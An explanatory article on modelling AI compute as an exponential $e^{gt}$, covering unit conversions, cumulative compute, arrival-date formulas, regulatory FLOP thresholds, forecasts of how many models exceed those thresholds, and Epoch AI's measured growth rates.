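# Exponential Compute Growth in AI Timeline and Race Models

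## What does it mean to say that compute grows as e^{0.3t}?

Compute is the computation used to build and run AI systems. It is easier to measure than most drivers of AI progress, so forecasters often start by projecting compute when they estimate the date of a future milestone. They usually assume exponential growth, $c(t) = e^{gt}$, where t is time and g is a fixed growth rate. With g = 0.3 and time in years, compute grows by 35% a year, doubles roughly every two years and four months, and is about twenty times larger after a decade.

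Curves like this appear in two kinds of model. A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes "compute-centric" timeline models as basing this estimate on trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. A race model represents two or more developers who each want to reach the milestone first, and calculates how much effort they make and how much danger they accept along the way.

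Not every race model needs a compute curve. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms advances its technology at unit speed until it decides to stop. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft student thesis, includes a compute curve by letting the price of compute fall exponentially while teams race to be the first to accumulate a required amount.

### What the word "compute" counts

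Some writers use "compute" for the physical equipment. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses it to mean specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. Calculations require a number, and *Transformative AI and Compute* distinguishes two ways to measure compute, as a quantity of operations or as a rate of operations per unit of time. The standard unit for the quantity is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. The unit for the rate is FLOP per second. The same work compares a quantity of operations to a distance. The time needed to perform ten million operations depends on the hardware, just as the time needed to travel a given distance depends on the vehicle.

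The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold based on the total compute used in training, rather than the rate at which it is used. The Act places extra requirements on providers of models that took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. A hypothetical chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would need $10^{10}$ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips working together without a break would reach the same total in under twelve days.

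The two senses are separate quantities in a model. The formula $e^{0.3t}$ describes the flow of compute, c(t), which is the compute that developers perform per unit of time at date t. Cumulative compute, C(T), is everything they have performed from the start up to date T, found by adding up the flow (formally, by integrating c(t)). The two are related in the same way as a car's speed and the distance it has traveled.

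A third quantity is installed compute, the total capacity of the chips in operation at a given date. Since chips differ in performance, analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 processor. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research organization Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

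Installed compute is a capacity, so it describes a rate rather than a running total, even though it is sometimes called "cumulative." In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put "cumulative global AI compute capacity" at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That figure adds up chips to measure how fast they could compute if they all ran at their peak, not how many operations they have performed so far. If chips stay busy for a constant fraction of the time and run at a constant fraction of their peak, the number of operations they perform per second is proportional to installed compute. The two then grow at the same rate, and a modeler can use one curve for both. If overall utilization changes, their growth rates differ.

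Authors also differ on whose compute they count and which uses of it they include. The two main uses are training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for its users. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data center, on the grounds that this number was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) counts a developer's training runs and experiments but leaves out inference. Gan counts all of a lab's compute and divides it among customers, research into stronger models, and research into safety.

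A growth rate that is right for one of these can be quite wrong for another. Suppose a lab's total compute grows by 35% in a year while the share it uses for training rises from 10% to 20%. Its training compute then grows by a factor of 2.7. The lab can't keep doubling that share, but the two growth rates could differ widely for a few years.

### Reading the formula term by term

At t = 0, compute is $c(0) = e^0 = 1$, because any nonzero number to the power zero is 1. The modeler has chosen to measure yearly compute as a multiple of its starting amount. If developers perform $10^{27}$ FLOP a year at the start (a made-up figure), then c = 4.5 means $4.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP a year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same convention. The first of Gan's two papers keeps the starting amount as a separate factor in front of the exponential, which gives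 the same curve with the units left in.

Because compute is set to 1 at the start, every other amount of compute must use the same unit, including the threshold Q, the amount at which the milestone arrives in the model. If Q is a cumulative total of 100, it equals a hundred years of compute at the starting pace. Moving the start date one year later makes the unit 1.35 times larger, so the same physical threshold becomes about 74, but the growth rate doesn't change.

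Next, the e and the 0.3. What makes growth exponential is that the increase at any moment is proportional to the amount already there. In symbols, $dc/dt = 0.3\,c(t)$. At the start compute is climbing at a pace of 0.3 units per year. Ten years in, when c has reached 20.1, it is climbing at about 6 units per year. Equal stretches of time therefore multiply compute by equal factors:

- after 1 year, 1.35
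- after 2 years, 1.82
- after 5 years, 4.48
- after 10 years, 20.1
- after 20 years, 403

Compute that grows as $e^{0.3t}$ increases by about 35% a year, not 30%, because 0.3 is the rate at each instant and the growth compounds within the year. A single 30% increase at the end of the year would multiply compute by 1.30. Twelve monthly increases of 2.5%, each applied to the previous month's total, would multiply it by $1.025^{12} \approx 1.345$. As the steps get smaller, the factor approaches $e^{0.3} \approx 1.350$.

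Compute doubles when $e^{0.3t} = 2$, which gives $t = \ln 2 / 0.3 \approx 2.31$ years. A tenfold rise takes $\ln 10 / 0.3 \approx 7.7$ years. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM, so compute grows by about 0.13 OOM a year. On a chart whose vertical axis has equal steps for each factor of ten, an exponential is a straight line, and its slope is the number of OOM per year. Because that slope is constant, exponential growth is also called growth at a constant rate.

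In this formula, compute c(t) depends only on time. The formula has no term for chip prices, investors' views, developers' actions or laws that might restrain them. Economists call such an input exogenous, meaning that nothing inside the model can change it. In both of Gan's papers, a lab can choose how to divide its compute, but not how much it has at any given time.

The earlier Bio Anchors model, which estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, assumes that hardware improves at a steady exponential rate. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* replaces that assumption with an endogenous model, in which hardware progress responds to spending on research and development.

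The value 0.3, which means growth of about 1.35 times a year, is a round number for illustration, not a measurement. It is close to the growth of AI chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 1.49 times a year, and far below that of the compute behind frontier language models, at 5 times a year. The forum post *Simplified bio anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* also uses 1.35 times a year in one scenario, which it derives from a 1.32-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar plus 3% economic growth. The rate therefore describes how much compute money can buy, and is a poor guide to how much compute developers will actually use.

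### Converting between units

People quote the same growth in at least four ways. If F is the annual growth factor, meaning how many times larger compute is after one year, then

$$g = \ln F, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{g}, \qquad \text{OOM a year} = \log_{10} F = \frac{g}{2.303}.$$

| Annual growth factor | g (per year) | Doubling time | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 0.30 | 2.31 years | 0.13 |
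| 1.49 | 0.40 | 1.74 years | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 6.0 months | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

The g column is the most useful for comparing two curves, because the time to reach any given multiple of today's compute is inversely proportional to g. Growth by a factor of 5 a year has a g 5.4 times that of growth by a factor of 1.35, so it produces a hundredfold rise in 2.9 years instead of 15.4. Comparing the yearly factors themselves would understate the difference, since 5 is only 3.7 times 1.35.

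### Three ways to misread 0.3

An exponent has to be a pure number, so the growth rate g has a unit, such as "per year" or "per month", that cancels the unit of t. In $e^{0.3t}$, the 0.3 is per year. If someone treats 0.3 as a monthly rate and enters t in months, compute grows by $e^{3.6}$, or about 37 times, in a single year. The correct monthly version is $e^{0.025t}$.

This is a real risk because some published models measure time in months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) sets the growth rate of installed compute at $\ln 2/6$, or about 0.116, per month. At that rate, compute doubles every six months and quadruples every year, so the yearly rate is g = 1.39. Although 0.116 is less than 0.3, compute in this model grows eightfold over eighteen months, while $e^{0.3t}$ with t in years grows by 57%.

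Growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year is a factor of $10^{0.3}$, or a doubling every year. Reading g = 0.3 as 0.3 OOM raises the annual factor from 1.35 to 2, and after ten years the total growth is 1,000 times instead of 20 times. The mistake is easy to make because both numbers are slopes on a logarithmic chart, differing only in the base of the logarithm. Epoch AI's dashboard can show growth as annual factors, doubling times or OOM. It lists the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter as growing by 0.40 OOM a year, a factor of 2.5. Using 0.40 as g would give a factor of 1.49, which happens to be the dashboard's figure for chip performance per dollar.

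Treating $e^{0.3t}$ as a 30% annual rise is the mildest of the three errors. Growth of 30% a year multiplies compute by 1.30 annually, so the matching rate is $g = \ln 1.3 \approx 0.26$, with a doubling time of 2.64 years. Writing $e^{0.3t}$ overstates this growth, giving a factor of 20.1 after ten years instead of 13.8. The error is nearly negligible for slow growth, because $g$ and the percentage almost coincide when both are small (2% a year is $g = 0.0198$).

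Using the annual percentage increase as g causes a large error at the speeds in the lower half of the table. Compute that grows by a factor of 5 each year rises 400% a year, but setting g = 4 would make it grow by a factor of about 55.

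## How does a growth rate become cumulative compute and an arrival date?

To get an arrival date from a growth rate g, a modeler also has to pick a threshold Q and find the date T at which cumulative compute C(T) reaches it. If Q is 100 times today's annual compute, developers reach it in 100 years with no growth and in 11.4 years with g = 0.3.

### Adding up the flow

Write $c_0$ for the flow at the start, so that $c(t) = c_0 e^{gt}$. In a short interval dt around date t, developers perform $c(t)\,dt$ of compute. Adding up all the intervals from the start to date T gives the integral

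$$C(T) = \int_0^T c_0 e^{gt}\,dt.$$

To evaluate it, look for a function whose slope is $e^{gt}$. The slope of $e^{gt}$ itself is $g e^{gt}$, which is too large by a factor of g, so the right function is $e^{gt}/g$. Its value at T minus its value at 0, times $c_0$, is the total:

$$C(T) = c_0\left(\frac{e^{gT}}{g} - \frac{e^{0}}{g}\right) = \frac{c_0}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right).$$

The −1 makes the total zero at the start. With $c_0 = 1$ and g = 0.3, the total is 1.17 after one year, 11.6 after five and 63.6 after ten. The one-year figure is plausible because the flow rises from 1 to 1.35 during the year, so its average must lie between those values. The formula divides by zero at g = 0, but for very small g the bracket is close to gT, so the total is close to $c_0 T$, the total for a constant flow.

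### Why most of the total is recent

Since $c_0 e^{gT}$ is just the flow at date T, the total can also take the form

$$C(T) = \frac{c(T) - c_0}{g}.$$

Once the flow is many times its starting level, $c_0$ hardly matters and the total is close to $c(T)/g$, which equals $1/g$ years of compute at the current rate. That is about 3.3 years at $g = 0.3$ and about 7.5 months at fivefold annual growth, where $g = 1.61$. The approximation is too high by a fraction $e^{-gT}$ of its own value. At $g = 0.3$ this error is 22% after five years and 5% after ten, while at fivefold growth it is 4% after two years.

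About half of the total therefore comes from the last doubling time. One doubling time ago, the flow was half what it is now, so the total was also about half, and developers have performed the rest since. In the g = 0.3 example, the final 2.3 years supply 52 of the 100 units. At fivefold annual growth, the final 5.2 months supply just over 50.

Progress toward the threshold therefore looks slow for most of the wait. At g = 0.3, developers have performed only 15% of the required compute after 5.7 years, which is half the total time. The remaining 85% would take another 15 years if compute stopped growing at that point, but takes only 5.7 years if growth continues.

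### Solving for the date

To find the arrival date, set C(T) equal to Q, multiply both sides by $g/c_0$, add 1, take the logarithm and divide by g:

$$\frac{c_0}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right) = Q \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{gT} = 1 + \frac{gQ}{c_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gQ}{c_0}\right).$$

Dividing $Q$, an amount of compute, by $c_0$, compute per year, gives the number of years the job would take at today's pace. The milestone's date depends only on this ratio and $g$, so we can calculate the date without knowing $Q$ or $c_0$ in FLOP.

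In the example $Q/c_0$ is 100, and the formula gives these dates:

| Annual growth factor | g (per year) | Years to arrival | Flow on arrival, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.35 | 0.30 | 11.4 | 31 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 4.9 | 93 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 3.6 | 140 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 3.2 | 162 |

Most of the reduction in waiting time comes from having any growth at all. Raising annual compute growth from zero to 35% brings the arrival date forward by nearly 89 years, while raising it from 2.5x to 5x brings it forward by 1.8 years. Those last two rates are roughly Epoch AI's figures for growth in chip capacity sold and in compute used for frontier training runs.

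### What errors in Q and g cost

The arrival date depends on the logarithm of Q, so even a bad estimate of Q has a limited effect on it. When $gQ/c_0$ is large, the 1 in the formula has little effect, and multiplying Q by ten delays the date by about $\ln 10 / g$, the time compute takes to grow tenfold. This is 7.7 years at g = 0.3 and 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth. The exact shifts at g = 0.3 are a little smaller because the 1 still matters slightly. If the true threshold is 1,000 years of today's flow instead of 100, the milestone arrives 7.6 years later, and if it is 10 years of flow, it arrives 6.8 years earlier. A mistake about $c_0$ has the same effect in the opposite direction.

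If a forecaster can only place Q within a range of six orders of magnitude, the possible arrival dates span about 46 years at g = 0.3, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. With fivefold annual growth, they span less than nine years.

Errors in g affect the date differently, because g appears both inside and outside the logarithm. In the example, the logarithm rises only from 3.4 to 5.1 as g increases more than fivefold, from 0.3 to about 1.6 (fivefold annual growth). The date is therefore roughly a constant divided by g, so it changes a lot with g when g is small and little when g is large. Raising g from 0.1 to 0.2 brings the date forward from 24.0 years to 15.2, while raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 brings the date forward by two months.

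Part of this is because 0.1 is a large fraction of a small rate. But even a 10% error in g, which changes both waits by about 7%, shifts the longer one by nine months and the shorter one by less than three. A modeler who assumes slow growth therefore has good reason to measure the rate carefully, whereas the bigger risk in assuming fast growth is that the rate won't last until T.

### Compute from before the start date

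The formula starts its count at t = 0. If Q is meant to include everything developers have performed so far, they have a head start. Call it S. They still have Q − S to go, and

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{g(Q - S)}{c_0}\right).$$

If the flow had always grown at the same rate g, the head start would be $c_0/g$, and the date would simplify to $T = \ln(gQ/c_0)/g$. For a threshold of 100 years' flow, including this head start brings the milestone forward by only 40 days at g = 0.3 and about a day and a half at fivefold growth.

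Past compute matters more when the threshold is low. If Q is only five years of today's flow and g = 0.3, past compute already covers 3.3 of those years, and counting it cuts the wait from 3.1 years to 1.4. The amount of past compute depends on how fast compute grew in the past, not on the rate the modeler assumes for the future. After a long stretch of fivefold annual growth, it would equal about 0.6 years of today's flow, even if growth then fell to 35% a year.

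### Three kinds of threshold

So far Q has been a running total, which suits a race like the one in Currie's thesis. But the Bio Anchors estimate and the EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold each apply to training a single model. A threshold can also be a level of installed capacity, such as a given number of H100-equivalents worldwide or in one data center. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

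Capacity needs no integral. If it grows as $e^{gt}$, it reaches m times today's level after $\ln m / g$ years. A single training run needs two more numbers, the share s of all compute that goes into the run and the run's duration d in years. Ignoring growth during the run, its size is about $s\,d\,c(t)$, which reaches Q when

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(\frac{Q}{s\,d\,c_0}\right).$$

Suppose the largest run takes 20% of all compute for 100 days. (The 20% is made up.) The same curve then crosses the three kinds of threshold at quite different dates, assuming that chips stay equally busy throughout:

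| Threshold | Date at g = 0.3 | Date at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total performed reaches 100 years of today's flow | 11.4 years | 3.2 years |
| One run uses 100 years of today's flow | 25.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Installed capacity reaches 100 times today's | 15.4 years | 2.9 years |

Even the order isn't fixed. The total gets there before capacity does on the slow curve, and after it on the fast one.

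Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, puts the world's installed compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. An H100 peaks at about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations a second, so together these chips could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 50 minutes, or in under three hours at 30% of their peak. A limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP on the world's accumulated compute would therefore be useless, but the same limit on one training run separated only a handful of known models from the rest in 2025.

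Forecasters can also project the size of a run without starting from the world's total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) multiplies the money spent on hardware for the largest run, the computing speed that a dollar buys, and the run's duration. In the median scenario, spending triples each year, speed per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, and duration grows about 13% a year from 100 days. Because these quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add, so g is 1.10 + 0.26 + 0.12 = 1.48. This is a factor of 4.4 a year, close to the 4.6 that Epoch AI uses as the historical trend.

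Halving the share s that a developer puts into its largest run delays the date the run reaches any given size by one doubling time. Something like this happened in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining (the first and traditionally largest stage of training) to keep up with the jumps between earlier GPT models, but it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in the article that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have tied up roughly half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Further training of existing models offered gains for less compute, so the company put its compute there.

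### Counting the models above a line

A regulator with a fixed threshold cares about every run that crosses it, and not only the largest. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will have crossed $10^{25}$ FLOP, the EU's line, and $10^{26}$, the line in the AI Diffusion Framework that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Their method takes total compute and divides it up:

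- They let the compute for all AI work grow by about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast written for the AI 2027 scenario, and 6.3, the growth in total training compute that they found in Epoch AI's database of notable models for 2017–2023. The 3.4 gets three times the weight, which they call a subjective choice.
- They give 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
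- They let the year's largest model take between 5% and 50% of that training compute, and spread the compute over model sizes as developers did in 2017–2023. About 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
- They draw models at random in each size range until the compute for that range runs out, then count. They repeat this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

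The median projection for the end of 2028 is 165 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. The median for models above $10^{26}$ FLOP is 81, with a range of 45 to 148.

In this forecast, compute grows exponentially, but the cumulative number of models above a fixed threshold grows roughly with the square of time. In the historical data, models ten times larger get about ten times the compute as a group, so each factor of ten in size contains roughly the same number of new models. The median forecast has about 15 a year in the top factor of ten. Growth of 4.1 times a year moves the largest model up by 0.6 orders of magnitude annually, which should raise the number of new models above a fixed threshold by about nine each year. The median forecasts roughly match this, with 22 new models above $10^{25}$ in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years.

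This also makes the count a poor way to estimate g. When Kumar and Manning change the weights so that compute grows about 3.7x a year, the median count for 2028 falls to 150, and at about 4.85x it rises to 195. With growth unchanged, sampling the largest model's share differently lowers the median to 137.

Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% range. This is limited support for the forecast, because they had fitted the model to data that include those years. For the end of 2024, their median forecast was 23 AI models above $10^{25}$, and Epoch AI had found 24, but for this forecast they had set the largest AI model to its actual size.

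The forecast's first real test is 2025. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the newest from around the middle of that year. Linear interpolation between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025 (45) gives 34 at midyear, almost exactly the same number. The match is partly luck, because the list contains many guesses. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI names 22 more that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

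A later table from Epoch AI, covering models up to June 2026, lists three more above $10^{25}$: xAI's Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. This brings the identified total for 2025 to 36, toward the low end of the forecast range of 32 to 64. The two sources list only Grok 3, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 above $10^{26}$. That count of three is at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025 (3 to 11, with a median of 7). Epoch AI's own projection of about 10 notable models by 2026 looks somewhat high on the same evidence.

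These are minimum counts, and the true numbers probably exceed them by a growing margin. The table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8, all 2026 models from developers with plenty of hardware. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, and a direct estimate requires those figures. So nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence whether the forecast for the end of 2026 (77 models above $10^{25}$, range 51 to 119) is accurate so far. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold within months. The median forecast adds 32 models during the year, which is the same order of magnitude.

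The highest threshold is easier to check, because a record-breaking run is hard to overlook. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 2 models above $10^{27}$ FLOP by the end of 2026, with a range of 0 to 5, and 10 by the end of 2027. The largest run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary is still Grok 4's, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have passed $10^{27}$ around the end of that year. Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend, and a developer could have passed the threshold without announcing it. You, in the Transformer article, didn't expect a new run of that size until 2027.

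## How fast has AI compute grown?

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Most other measured rates fall between the two. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets where they exist.

| Quantity | Period | Annual growth factor | g (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 (4–6) | 1.61 (1.39–1.79) |
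| Training compute, all notable models | since 2010 | 4.7 (4.3–5.2) | 1.55 (1.46–1.65) |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1 | 1.41 |
| Cost of training runs | not given | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Installed compute worldwide | since 2022 | 3.3 (2.7–4.1) | 1.19 (0.99–1.41) |
| Largest single data center | since August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Capacity of chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
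| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | recent years | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 (1.36–1.66) | 0.40 (0.31–0.51) |

All of these numbers trace back to Epoch AI, whose November 2026 dashboard supplies the rates for frontier training, training cost, chips sold and performance per dollar. Because the numbers share data and assumptions, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between estimates from independent groups.

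### Training runs

Analysts estimate g for training compute by plotting the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fitting a straight line. The fivefold figure is for language models that ranked among the five largest, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

A wider fit by Epoch AI covers 428 notable models released since 2010. A model counts as notable if it has many citations, a record benchmark result, historical importance or many users. In this fit, compute grows by a factor of 4.7 a year, although the headline figure for the same data is 4.4. The line accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, which leaves a lot of scatter. For example, Google DeepMind's earth-science model FGN and xAI's Grok 4 came out four weeks apart in the summer of 2025, and Grok 4 used about 50,000 times more compute.

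### Chips sold and chips installed

The capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing within that period, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

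Installed compute has grown faster than sales. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, reports that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Part of the difference arises because that average includes the 2023 surge. Another part arises because installed compute accumulates, so it can keep growing quickly after a surge in sales, even when sales growth slows.

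According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), installed compute tripled in 2025, and the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the capacity added in 2024. Set the stock at the end of 2024 to 1 and ignore retired chips. Then:

- The industry added 2 units in 2025, which brought the stock to 3.
- It had added 2/2.7 = 0.74 units in 2024, so the stock at the end of 2023 was 0.26, and it grew 3.9-fold during 2024.
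- If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they come to 5 units. The stock rises from 3 to 8, a factor of 2.7.

So the growth rate of the compute stock falls toward the growth rate of sales, even if sales never slow down. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the latest yearly growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times, close to what this arithmetic predicts. Assuming that compute will keep tripling every year, as it did in 2025, would project the lingering effect of the 2023 surge into the future.

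Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. If chips take one quarter to start running, about 16 million were in operation, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. A constant delay lowers the curve without changing the growth rate g, but the delay may be shrinking. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. If that was typical, running compute grew faster than the total compute sold.

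The largest single sites have grown at similar speeds. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. It also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers, measured from 2019, grew 2.5 times a year. These figures are peak ratings, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that theoretical performance doesn't necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training.

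### OpenAI's capacity

A race model needs compute figures for individual developers, and OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its own capacity over several years. It reported data-center power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into computing capacity using chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

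In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated capacity in 2023, 2024 and 2025 at roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) refined these estimates in September to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for 2025. Capacity therefore grew 17-fold in two years, or by a factor of 4.1 a year. If the 2023 figure is right, the 2025 interval implies annual growth by a factor of 3.5 to 4.6. The 2023 figure is also uncertain, because it is derived from a power capacity given to one significant digit.

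Reported cloud spending of $16 billion in 2025 gives a broadly similar estimate of that year's capacity. But the data cover only one company over two years, which Epoch AI doesn't consider enough to establish a stable trend.

The figure also covers all of OpenAI's uses of its own compute, including inference. The company split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, whereas in 2024 a larger share went to research and development. If the 2024 share was 60% (a hypothetical number), compute for research and development grew only 3.8-fold in 2025, while total capacity grew 4.5-fold. The smaller number is the relevant one for a model in which research compute drives progress.

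The figure excludes some inference on OpenAI's models because Microsoft runs it on its own machines. Including it might add about 25% to the total.

### Earlier estimates, and why they disagree

OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered training runs from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It found that compute for the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is a factor of 11.5 a year, or g = 2.4. If this rate had continued from AlexNet until GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest run would have used about $6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$, nearly 3,000 times less.

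Sevilla and co-authors collected a wider set of models in 2022 and found growth of about 4 times a year from 2010 to 2022, with slower growth among large-scale models after 2016. Two years later, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the exercise with three times as many compute estimates. It recommended a summary figure of 4 to 5 times a year, but the same database supports many other rates:

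| Models and period (all to May 2024) | Annual growth factor (90% interval) | g |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models, from 2010 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 1.41 |
| All notable models, from February 2022 | 4.4 (1.5–11.8) | 1.48 |
| Ten largest at release, from 2010 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 1.67 |
| Ten largest, from 2018, without two AlphaGo models | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 1.44 |
| Ten largest, from 2018, with the AlphaGo models | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 1.19 |
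| Notable language models, from June 2017 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 2.25 |
| Ten largest language models, from mid-2020 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 1.61 |

The choice of models makes the biggest difference to estimates of compute growth. Compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year because they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. After that, it grew about as fast as compute for frontier models in general. Extrapolating the catch-up would have been the same mistake as extrapolating OpenAI's 2018 trend.

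The estimate also depends on the start date. A short window gives a very uncertain slope, as the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 shows, while a long one can hide a change in the growth rate. For the ten largest models, an exponential with a break around 2018 fits better than a single exponential, and it did so in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. Epoch AI suggests that developers could scale up quickly on small clusters of ordinary chips before the break and needed large dedicated clusters afterward, though it isn't confident in this explanation. For notable models as a whole, no alternative clearly fits better than a constant growth rate.

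The measured growth rate also depends on whether outliers are included. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017, used most of their training compute on simulated games. Including them makes earlier growth look faster and lowers the recent rate from 4.2 to 3.3. The compute estimates for these models may also have changed. In a later table, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at $6.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about a tenth of its figure for the translation system GNMT from the year before. By those figures, AlphaGo Zero, the last model in OpenAI's 2018 trend, was not an outlier.

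Epoch AI also tested the summary figure by projecting forward from GPT-3, released in May 2020. At a growth rate of 4 times a year, the largest model would have used $1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP when GPT-4 came out and $4 \times 10^{25}$ when Google's Gemini Ultra followed in December 2023. At 5 times a year, the figures would have been $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $8 \times 10^{25}$. The estimates for the actual models, $2 \times 10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{25}$, fall between the two projections. This is more a consistency check than a forecast, because the data behind the growth rates included both models. A forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3's release would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year, the rate for notable models, and 6.9, the rate for frontier models.

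Whether compute grows by a factor of 4 or 5 a year makes little difference to an arrival date. In the earlier example, where the threshold is 100 years of today's flow, the milestone shifts by about five months.

### More chips, better chips, longer runs

A training run's compute is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these for frontier models from 2018 onward:

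| Component | Annual growth factor (10th–90th percentile) | g | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 (1.50–1.91) | 0.52 | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 (1.37–1.71) | 0.43 | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 (1.36–1.48) | 0.34 | about 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6 times a year, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2. The two differ because Epoch AI doesn't have all three numbers for every model. For models with all three, the product grows 4.3 times a year. Chip utilization may also have grown about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models have data on this.

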